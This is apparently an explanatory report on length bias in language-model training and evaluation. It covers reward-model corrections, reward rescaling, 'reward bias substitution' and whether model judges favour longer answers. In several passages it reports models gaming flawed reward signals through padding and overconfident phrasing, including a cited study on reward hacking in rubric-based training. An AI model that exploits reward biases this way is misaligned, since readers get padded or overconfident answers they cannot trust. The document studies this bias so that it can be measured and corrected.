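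Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could also lengthen answers, because it rewards correct results and longer working often helps a model reach them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output on benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models. These are exam questions, though, so much of the extra text may be useful. In Epoch AI's data on a mock mathematics competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 593 tokens and scored 8%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released four months after that version, averaged 1,436 tokens and scored 22%.

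Longer reasoning also does not necessarily make the final answer longer. YapBench tested 14 models with reasoning both on and off, counting only the text the user sees. For nine of them, the index changed by less than ten characters. Among the other five, reasoning tripled the index of Qwen-Plus, from 267 to 800, and halved that of DeepSeek-V3.2, from 426 to 215. In SlopCode Bench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote less wasteful code at the higher effort setting. These comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning while the model answers. They can't measure how training on checkable tasks changed the way a model writes, because the effects of that training are present at every setting.

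Product settings could also affect length. Since August 2026, paying ChatGPT users have had a slider for how much effort the model puts into a response, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). The slider does not set length directly, but its default could influence it. Standing instructions in the ChatGPT or Claude apps cannot explain the excess text in the YapBench results, because Borisov and colleagues bypassed the apps and sent no instructions of their own. Most of the excess must come from how developers trained the models, though some providers may add hidden instructions. One model, Olmo 3.1, referred to a system prompt in its reasoning even though the researchers had not sent one.

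Developers may have a financial motive for wordiness. They usually charge businesses that build on their models by the token, so longer answers bring in more money. With a flat monthly subscription the incentive is reversed, because extra text uses computing time and earns nothing. Models can also be wordy when their developer has little to sell. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI gives its Olmo models away, yet Olmo 3.1 had an index of 530, nearly twice the median in the ranking.

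A developer that wants more revenue can also raise its prices. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, reported in September that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in the firm's coding index. This is evidence against a strategy of selling as many tokens as possible, although the count includes reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer. It is also weak evidence about what OpenAI's staff considered when they set the length of ordinary chat replies.

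To tell which part of training lengthens answers, researchers have to compare the same model before and after a single stage of training. Outsiders can do this with open models but not with ChatGPT or Claude. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open model Apertus 70B for medicine lengthened its average HealthBench answer from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. Its score rose by 10 points, or by 4.6 after the adjustment for length. Training examples can therefore lengthen answers without any further round of preference training.

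Reinforcement learning can also make answers shorter. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained a model against medical rubrics, and the model's average final answer fell from 683 tokens to 364, while its reasoning fell from 536 tokens to 422. But in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers nearly tripled in length. Both papers used rubric training, so the type of training alone does not determine whether answers grow. The difference may lie in what each set of rubrics rewarded.

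## Attempts to remove the bias, and their side effects

Researchers have weakened the link between length and reward in RLHF by changing the preference data, building reward models that score length separately, adjusting the scores of existing reward models, or changing how much reward a long answer earns during training. Some of these corrections also made models worse in ways that the usual tests don't measure.

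### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs that might have taught the reward model something about quality. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead generate additional counterfactual pairs that vary either length or content while keeping the other much the same.

For the compliance officer's question, a pair of the first sort might contain the one-page answer and a three-page version with the same rule, exception and deciding fact. A pair of the second sort might contain the one-page answer and a different one-page answer that gets the exception wrong. Length doesn't distinguish the answers in the second pair, so the reward model has to learn from their content. Kim and colleagues report that the method reduced length bias in the reward model and led the language model to write more concisely.

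The method depends on changing an answer's length without changing its content. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model make answers wordier, some of the rewrites contained new facts. A reward model trained to treat such a pair as equal in content would learn to ignore information as well as padding.

### Scoring length separately

*ODIN* (2024) replaces the reward model's single scoring layer with two, called heads, one for quality and one for length. The developer fits both to the raters' choices. The length head is meant to capture whatever part of those choices length can explain, so the developer then discards it and trains the language model on the quality score alone.

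To keep the two heads apart, the developer adds a term to the quantity that fitting minimizes. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use this version in a similar model:

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

The first part is smallest when the quality score has no linear correlation with length. The second part lowers the total more as the length score tracks length more closely. Another term discourages the two heads from relying on the same features of the answer.

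The ODIN paper compared methods by the quality they achieved at a given length, because a quality score alone can hide growing verbosity. The baselines included length penalties and other tuned training settings. ODIN achieved a better trade-off between quality and length than these baselines under both reinforcement learning algorithms tested.

### Subtracting the effect of length afterwards

A developer can also correct the scores of a finished reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true score and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from the average score of answers of similar length, and subtract it:

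corrected gap = (score 1 − score 2) − (average score at length 1 − average score at length 2)

In the earlier invented example, answer A scored 2.3 with 150 words and answer B scored 2.6 with 400. If 400-word answers score half a point more than 150-word answers on average, the corrected gap is (2.3 − 2.6) − (−0.5), or 0.2 points in favor of A, which is the actual difference in quality.

The correction can vary with length because the averages come from a fitted curve. If the premium fades in longer answers, as Zhao and colleagues found, deducting a fixed amount per word would penalize those answers for points they had not received.

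Huang and colleagues applied the correction to 33 reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The average score rose by 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 points from subtracting a fixed 0.001 from the reward for each character. With the correction, individual models gained as much as 9.22 points or lost as much as 1.02, and the more biased ones tended to gain more. The calculation takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 answers.

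The method makes the strong assumption that longer answers are on average no better than shorter ones. If 400-word answers are more useful, part of their higher average score reflects quality, and the correction removes that part too.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found a similar loss using a benchmark that separates pairs in which the better answer has the more elaborate style from pairs in which the worse one does. For one reward model, Huang and colleagues' correction raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% where the worse answer was more elaborate, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% where the better answer was. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so the correction mostly moved errors from one group of pairs to the other.

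Length bias can still affect training after a correction has nearly removed it from a benchmark-wide average, because RLHF compares answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to five reward models. Across a whole benchmark, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four leading models ended up with negative correlations, meaning they favored shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics questions, all five models ended up favoring longer answers.

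Fein and colleagues tried to remove length from the reward model's internal calculations. They took the average difference between the model's internal representations of long and short correct solutions, then deleted that component whenever the model scored an answer. This reduced the length bias in models that favored length and in models that penalized it, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. In Lamparth and colleagues' retest, the method improved results for four of the five reward models but worsened them in at least one setting.

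Shinoda and colleagues instead fixed fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons at their median values, choosing neurons whose activity tracked length or other features of style. This largely avoided the trade-off, though perhaps only because the method changes so little. When the worse answer was more elaborate, the accuracy of the reward model described above fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

### Rescaling rewards during training

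Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, correct for length while the language model is training. In the kind of reinforcement learning they use, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average reward more likely. Their method, group relative reward rescaling, shrinks each reward according to the answer's length:

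rescaled reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

They set α at 0.33. An answer of average length then keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%.

The more common approach is to subtract a penalty for length, which can make a short, useless answer the best choice. In this invented group of three answers, the average length is 400 words and rewards run from 0 to 1:

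| | Reward | Words | After deducting 0.25 per 100 words | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.9 | 400 | −0.10 | 0.68 |
| Good answer with padding | 0.9 | 760 | −1.00 | 0.55 |
| Poor one-line answer | 0.1 | 40 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

After the deduction, the poor answer ranks first. Rescaling keeps it last because its reward is close to zero, so being short preserves very little. A smaller deduction would also rank these three answers correctly, but in Li, Lou and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a penalty lowered the quality reward at every strength they tried.

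Comparing each answer with its own group also accounts for difficult prompts, where all the answers tend to be long. In a test on competition mathematics, ordinary training produced a score of 41.0 with about 12,900 tokens per answer, including the reasoning. Training with a hard limit of 4,000 tokens reduced the score to 32.5. Rescaling produced a score of 44.0 with about 8,800 tokens per answer.

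For chat, Li, Lou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. The March 2026 paper gives its scores on two benchmarks that use a model judge:

| | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| After ordinary training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
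| After training with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard, ordinary training doubled the average answer length, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With rescaling, the length stayed nearly the same, at 1,178 tokens, while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Ordinary training alone reached 90.6, so rescaling added only 2.2 points. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the two methods tied at about 86, but answers were 42% shorter with rescaling. The experiment is strong evidence that the extra thousand or so tokens weren't needed for the improvement, at least as measured by a model judge.

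It also suggests that cleaning the preference data is not enough. The experiment used a reward model from Skywork, whose developers, according to Fein and colleagues, had curated their data to remove a preference for wordy answers. Ordinary training against this reward model still doubled the length of responses.

A stable length can still be too long, because the formula compares an answer with the model's other answers, not with the shortest answer that would be enough. If the original 1,171 tokens were twice what readers needed, the 1,178 were still about twice as many as needed. A higher α would shorten the answers further, but when Li, Lou and colleagues raised it to 1.0, the model improved little over its starting point.

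### When the longer answer is preferred

Some prompts call for longer answers than others. Bu and colleagues contrast a question about what makes garlic spicy with a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old. They argue that corrections such as ODIN discourage length equally in both cases, which makes the reward model less accurate.

To test this, they trained reward models on WebGPT, one of the datasets Singhal and colleagues used, and divided the answer pairs by whether the raters had preferred the longer answer. The table shows how often each reward model disagreed with the raters.

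| | Errors when raters preferred the longer answer | Errors when they did not | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 19% | 64% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 44% | 37% | 59.1% |
| ODIN | 45% | 39% | 57.9% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 30% | 47% | 63.2% |

Balancing and ODIN fixed many of the standard model's errors, but their error rates were more than double the standard model's on pairs where raters had chosen the longer answer. The language models trained on these scores had a similar weakness. With GPT-4o as judge, the ODIN-trained model won 30% of comparisons against the standard one and lost 22% on prompts where length should not matter. On prompts that Bu and colleagues classed as sensitive to length, it won 26% and lost 40%.

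These figures do not prove that the longer answers were better, because Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the raters' choices, which may themselves reflect length bias. Some of ODIN's "errors" could therefore be correct scores. The judge might also favor length. But Bu and colleagues' basic point does not depend on these labels, because explaining something to a beginner often takes more words than naming a chemical.

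Their own method keeps both heads and adds a third that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

score = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

Responses from the language model trained this way averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the standard model and 206 for ODIN. The model beat the standard one in 37% of comparisons and lost to it in 28%. Allowing some preference for length thus worked better in this test than trying to eliminate it.

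### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a correction that removes exactly the right amount of length bias can make a model worse if the reward model has other biases. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points per word, and also adds 0.3 points to answers that express no doubt. The compliance officer's question turns on a fact about the client that the model does not know. One answer explains this, while the other leaves it out (all numbers invented):

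| | Quality | Words | Premium for length | Premium for confidence | Score | Score without length premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the doubt | 2.0 | 300 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Omits the doubt | 1.8 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Before the correction, the careful answer, which is the better one, scores higher partly because it is longer. Stating a doubt takes words, and the points for length make up for those the answer loses by sounding less confident. Once the developer removes the points for length, the overconfident answer scores higher. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, training would favor the careful answer by about 20 to 1 before the correction and the overconfident one by nearly 3 to 1 afterward.

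Correcting for length bias changes which answers score highest, so training can shift toward another feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Confidence is a likely candidate. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

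To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with penalties of zero, four and eight reward points per 100 tokens, running each version four times. Going from no penalty to the strongest one had these effects:

- The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170.
- The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.
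- Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change.

The model's confidence also became less informative. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, the probability that it had expressed more confidence in the correct one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The penalty caused these changes, since confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's levels without it.

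The penalty made answers a sixth shorter but lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, a large loss for a small reduction in length. However, the experiment tested only one small model and simply subtracted a penalty, an approach that Li, Lou and colleagues also found harmful. Confidence rose modestly, and the experiment does not show that this rise caused the fall in accuracy. The penalty may have caused both changes separately.

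Not every related bias grew in the training experiment. The length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy, meaning agreement intended to please the user. An increase might have been expected because, in a separate analysis of 14,375 replies to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that replies siding with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest.

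Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues proved that this cannot rule out the replacement of one bias with another. They constructed four cases that differed only in the starting language model. The reward model, correction and test answers were the same, so every possible test score was identical. Training produced an improvement with no new bias in the first case, an improvement with a new bias in the second, a harmful swap of biases in the third, and an overcorrection in the fourth. To distinguish these outcomes, a developer has to examine what the model writes after training and measure other biases as well as length.

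The proof shows that substitution can go unnoticed, but it does not establish that this is common. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to rule it out. In five of them, actual quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve of the other 25 reported better results from the trained model but did not track the other biases that training might have strengthened.

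### What developers do in released products

Developers try to limit the length of their models' answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes Claude Opus 4.7 as "quite verbose", which the company says makes the model smarter on hard problems. Anthropic used training and prompting to reduce the verbosity. It has not published measurements of what the training changed, but it reported a side effect of the prompting.

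On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing before the release had found no harm. After users complained about declining quality, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in programming performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on April 20. The company says other prompt changes also contributed, so the word limits may not account for all the harm.

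Model developers also let users make part of the choice. Claude Code has an effort setting, and raising it makes the model think more but slows responses and increases usage. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* refers developers to this setting if easy requests take too long. Like ChatGPT's slider, the setting does not directly control length, so a user who wants a carefully considered one-line answer needs high effort and low verbosity.

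The default also matters more than whether users can change it. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. When users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people stayed on medium. It restored the higher default in April. Many users would probably leave a verbosity setting alone too, in which case the developer's default would determine the length of most answers.

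OpenAI's Model Spec is its public account of how its models should behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A later revision had a section on style with default guidance on formatting and delivery. OpenAI explains in *sharing the latest model spec* that this guidance is meant to ensure clarity and usability.

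OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes "intended behavior", so its rules are not evidence of how the models write. The 2024 version also told models to ask clarifying questions when necessary. Yet when Borisov and colleagues gave GPT-5, released in 2025, unclear inputs that called for only a brief question, it typically wrote much more.

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its AI rulebook drops most of the style rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new document. With fewer rules, length depends more on how well the models judge what each user needs, so answers could become longer or shorter.

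### What a correction can achieve

A developer can remove much of a general preference for length, and Li, Lou and colleagues' results suggest that this need not reduce quality. But a reward model bases its score only on the prompt and the answer. If a compliance officer clearing a queue and another building a file for a supervisor type the same question, the reward model gives the same nine-page memo the same score for both. The weight in Bu and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it depends only on the prompt.

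A perfectly corrected reward model would therefore favor the answer that best suits the people who send that prompt, taken together. If nine officers in ten only need to know whether to check the client again, the model might reward the ten-word answer. The tenth officer would get too little information, even though no length bias remained.

A language model might infer an officer's purpose from earlier conversations, and Constantin reports that the revised Model Spec has new guidance on using past chats and memories. That could help an officer who clears the same queue every morning, but earlier conversations would not show that today's question is for the supervisor's file.

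## Whether a model can tell when more text stops helping

Suppose the compliance officer has the one-page answer about rechecking the client's identity and is wondering whether to ask for more. A stop signal, meaning anything in a model's behavior from which the user could tell that further output is no longer worth having, would help the officer decide. The end of the answer might be one, and so might a reply of "No, that covers it" when the officer asks whether anything is missing.

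The argument that users cannot rely on such signals has four premises:

1. The point where text stops adding value depends on the reader's purpose, knowledge and time.
2. The scores used in training came from people or models that did not bear the cost of reading, checking and acting on the answers.
3. Where a model ends an answer therefore reflects a learned habit, not an estimate of what the next passage is worth to this reader.
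4. Asking the model whether more is needed makes it a model judge, and model judges can share the bias toward length.

If all this is right, whether a model stops or keeps writing doesn't show whether more text would help. The premise about model judges had strong support in 2023, but the evidence on current judges is mixed.

### The reader's purpose

The ten-word answer, the page and the nine-page memo each suited some officer, so whether a passage is worth reading can depend on the reader. But a closing summary that repeats the first page is useless to nearly everyone, and a model could leave it out without knowing who asked. It is harder for a model to judge text that would inform some readers, such as the history of the rule.

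The user can also tell the model what the answer is for. An officer who writes "I only need to decide whether to hold today's transfer" gives the model reason to put the deciding fact first and the comparison with two other countries last. Current models can plausibly rank points this way, but that is an inference from their general ability, not a measured result. A ranking also doesn't establish where to stop. If the model lists twelve considerations in order of importance, the officer still has to decide whether to read the fifth, based on how long it takes to check and what a wrong decision would cost the bank.

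The value of adding another paragraph depends on how long it takes to read and check, which the officer knows, and on its content, which the model may have. That content could include a change to the rule that the officer has never heard of and so could not ask about. Stating the purpose helps, but the officer can describe only the decision, not the unknown facts that might change it.

### Whose costs the training scores include

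Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *From Lists to Emojis* that typical RLHF uses a small group of hired raters to stand in for real users.

Some preference data comes from people who asked the question themselves. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a question, read replies from two anonymous models and choose the better one. In about 50,000 of these comparisons, the preferred replies averaged 192 words and the others 160. In a benchmark where GPT-4 chose the better reply, the averages were 325 and 239. These figures suggest that letting users rate replies to their own questions would not be enough to produce a preference for short answers, although they do not separate length from quality. Arena users spend time reading, but the site does not require them to verify a reply or sign their name to it.

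Developers can also penalize length directly by deducting points for extra tokens, but the penalty is the same whether the reader has ten seconds or an afternoon. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems usually doesn't account for the reader at all, because a program that checks only the result gives the same score to a solution that takes an hour to follow as to one that takes a minute.

### Why an answer ends where it does

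A language model writes one token at a time and stops when it selects a special end marker. Training determines how probable that marker is after any given text. This procedure doesn't require the model to estimate how useful another paragraph would be, although training could produce something that works like such an estimate.

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models skip the working when a question needs none. They took school mathematics problems, removed the final question, and asked instead for a number the problem already stated. One problem mentions that a large pizza has 16 slices and then asks how many slices a large pizza has. Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, added up the slices in two large and two small pizzas and answered 48.

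Chiang and Lee counted any answer that contained a calculation as redundant. They then repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model it could omit the reasoning if the question was simple enough.

| | Redundant answers | Redundant answers when allowed to skip reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude 2 | 74.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-2-70b | 80.3% | 54.4% |
| Llama-2-7b | 88.6% | 32.7% |

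The extra work often coincided with mistakes. In the first test, ChatGPT was right 97% of the time when it did not calculate and 61% when it did.

Chiang and Lee interpret the drop in redundancy as a sign that the models can recognize some questions as easy. But every question in the set was meant to be easy, so the added sentence may just have made the models calculate less on any question. Either way, without the added sentence, the models seem to treat anything that resembles a mathematics problem as one by default. All of these models are now old, and newer ones might do better.

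Where a model stops writing can be informative even if it stops out of habit. An experienced clerk may finish letters at about the right place without thinking about it. Similarly, if the answers used in training were mostly the right length for the people who asked, a model trained on them would tend to stop at about the right place. Its stopping would then be some evidence that further text would have mattered less.

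This objection is serious, and any reply has to be based on how current models write. Many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to Drozdov and colleagues' legal questions were far longer than the attorneys' but still incomplete, and readers can learn little from where such an answer ends.

### Stopping early in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which makes it easier to study when they stop. On problems with a known answer, researchers can see when the model first reaches it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) compares the full length of the working with the shortest opening part from which the correct answer can be recovered. The models kept writing far past that point, especially in mathematics. But the researchers could identify the point only because they knew the answer. A model solving a problem has no correct answer to check its result against,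 and some of the later steps may be useful checks.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones in nearly all the models it tested. A user who can see the model's working could therefore treat unusually long working as a reason to doubt the result. This helps catch wrong answers, but a correct answer can still contain far more than the officer needs.

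Developers can also train models to stop sooner. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) studied two small models on math problems. For a given question, accuracy rose with response length up to a point, then fell. Fine-tuning a model to prefer shorter responses, without showing it which were correct, saved tokens and kept accuracy relatively high.

But the right amount of reasoning varies with the task. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges with different limits on the length of their reasoning. On one set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged solutions correctly 96% of the time with a limit of 10 tokens and 86% with a limit of 8,192. With the higher limit, it tended to follow the plausible steps of a wrong solution and judge it correct. On a test of identifying what pronouns refer to, longer reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71% to 95%.

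In mathematics, a program can check whether a shorter response still reaches the right answer. To train a model to stop at the right point in a compliance memo, a developer would need a way to score whether the memo has said enough. That score would probably have to come from raters or a model judge, and neither would know how the compliance officer planned to use the memo.

### Following a length limit

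Models respond to instructions about length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models either to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, or to give as much detail as possible. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons on a benchmark when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for detail.

Older models, at least, do not always follow instructions to be brief. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, GPT-4o did not always keep to a short phrase when asked to. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning still used about 1,000 tokens on average for basic mathematics when constrained.

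Even if a model followed word limits perfectly, it would not need to tell when more text stops helping, because the user would have already decided the length. If the officer asks for 100 words and gets 98, the answer's length reflects the request, not whether another 50 words would have mattered. Anthropic had the same problem with the word limits it briefly added to Claude Code.

An instruction to be brief but keep everything necessary is different, because the officer has to trust the model to decide what is necessary.

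### Early evidence on model judges

When the officer asks whether anything is missing, the model has to evaluate its own answer, and experiments from 2023 and 2024 gave good reason to distrust such evaluations.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

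Longer blog posts might be better, so Saito and colleagues also compared the models' choices with human ones on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The models' choices usually matched the human ones when people had chosen the longer answer, but often differed when people had chosen the shorter. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 0.428 on a measure of bias that is zero when a model's choices match people's equally often in both cases.

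A preference for length could also outweigh correctness. Chiang and Lee paired each of roughly 200 needlessly long ChatGPT answers with a short, correct one of the form "The answer is 16". When both were correct, ChatGPT and GPT-4 preferred the long answer, often citing the short one's lack of detail. When the long answer was wrong, ChatGPT still consistently preferred it, while GPT-4 chose the short, correct answer 61% of the time and the long, wrong one 34% of the time.

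Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer a more favorable account of such judges. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the question. As the judge, GPT-4 preferred the original answer to the same answer pasted three times over and to answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Prompting GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

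Hu and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-4 was not simply counting words. That does not make its judgments more useful to the officer. Information mass leaves out the work of reading and checking a text, so a judge that rewards it would still favor the nine-page memo.

Judges that reward information can also choose the wrong answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images favored the more informative answer. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of comparisons, but barely better than chance when it was wrong in half.

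### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues devised a correction for length bias in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. They fit a regression to the judge's choices:

P(model preferred to baseline) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The model term captures how much better or worse the model is in general, and the instruction term allows for the difficulty of each task. The length term is:

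φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

Here φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices for this model. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra word counts for less as the gap grows. Dubois and colleagues get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

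Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the judge prefers the model's answer with probability logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was winning only because its answer was longer.

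The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to influence through length. These are the results for the version of GPT-4 that also served as the baseline:

| Instruction | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The length correction also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which uses human judges. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The concise answers still won less than half the time after the correction. Either they lacked something else the judge valued, or the regression did not remove the whole effect of length.

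*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate can be wrong if a model always writes at about the same length, because the regression then has no short answers to use in estimating how the model would do if it wrote less. Developers could also try to exploit the correction by cutting off answers that were going badly, so that the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. Dubois and colleagues added a weak penalty on φ to prevent this.

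The method's main limitation for the officer is that it compares two models at equal length without showing what that length should be. It also needs hundreds of comparisons, so it cannot correct a single reply in a chat.

### Model judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer judge models differ in whether they favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length so that an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward shorter answers at −0.12. When Soumik instead cut answers off, leaving them incomplete, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

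A much larger test found almost no effect of length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a standard set of answer pairs. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They caution that they used only one set of instructions and one measure, so the result does not show that the bias is gone.

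That caution is justified because Llama 3.3 70B, which had a correlation of only 0.001 in their test, had the strongest preference for length in Soumik's. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also found that Llama favored longer answers more than people did. Ordinary answer pairs differ in many ways besides length, so an overall correlation may miss a preference that appears when two answers have nearly equal content.

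The most recent judges penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used 500 pairs of answers that were meant to be equally correct and complete, but with one clearer. They padded either the better or the worse answer and told the judges to ignore length. The table shows how often five of the judges chose the better answer.

| | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
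|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored whichever answer was padded, but all five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested chose the better answer less often when it was padded. Some debiased reward models now penalize length in a similar way. Not all of the judges' choices against the padded answer may be mistakes, because the two answers differed mainly in clarity, and padding the clearer one could have made it the worse of the two.

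It is therefore no longer safe to assume that length bias will lead a current model to recommend more text. The model might instead recommend cutting too much. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model rating answers for verbosity mostly rated useful answers as too wordy, then wrote, "I lack a calibrated threshold for 'necessary' vs 'extra'". A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but the ratings in the example do show the opposite error from length bias.

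Bias also affects verdicts more when two options are close. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people rated two answers as equal and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time, although the judges it names are older or small models. *AudioJudge* (2025) found the same preference in models that judge spoken answers. Lukassen and colleagues also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of text. In most of their tests, irrelevant cues reversed 30% of the verdicts these models had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. The choice between a memo and the same memo with one more paragraph is usually close.

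All of these judges compared two finished answers, but the officer is asking whether to continue, which concerns text that does not exist yet. It is uncertain how well the findings apply to that question. Its wording might matter more than any preference for length, since asking "Is anything missing?" encourages a model to add text and asking "What could I cut?" encourages it to delete some.

### Offers, revisions and reviews

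The amount of text can also grow across turns, when the model offers more work, the officer asks for another revision, or a review reveals another fault.

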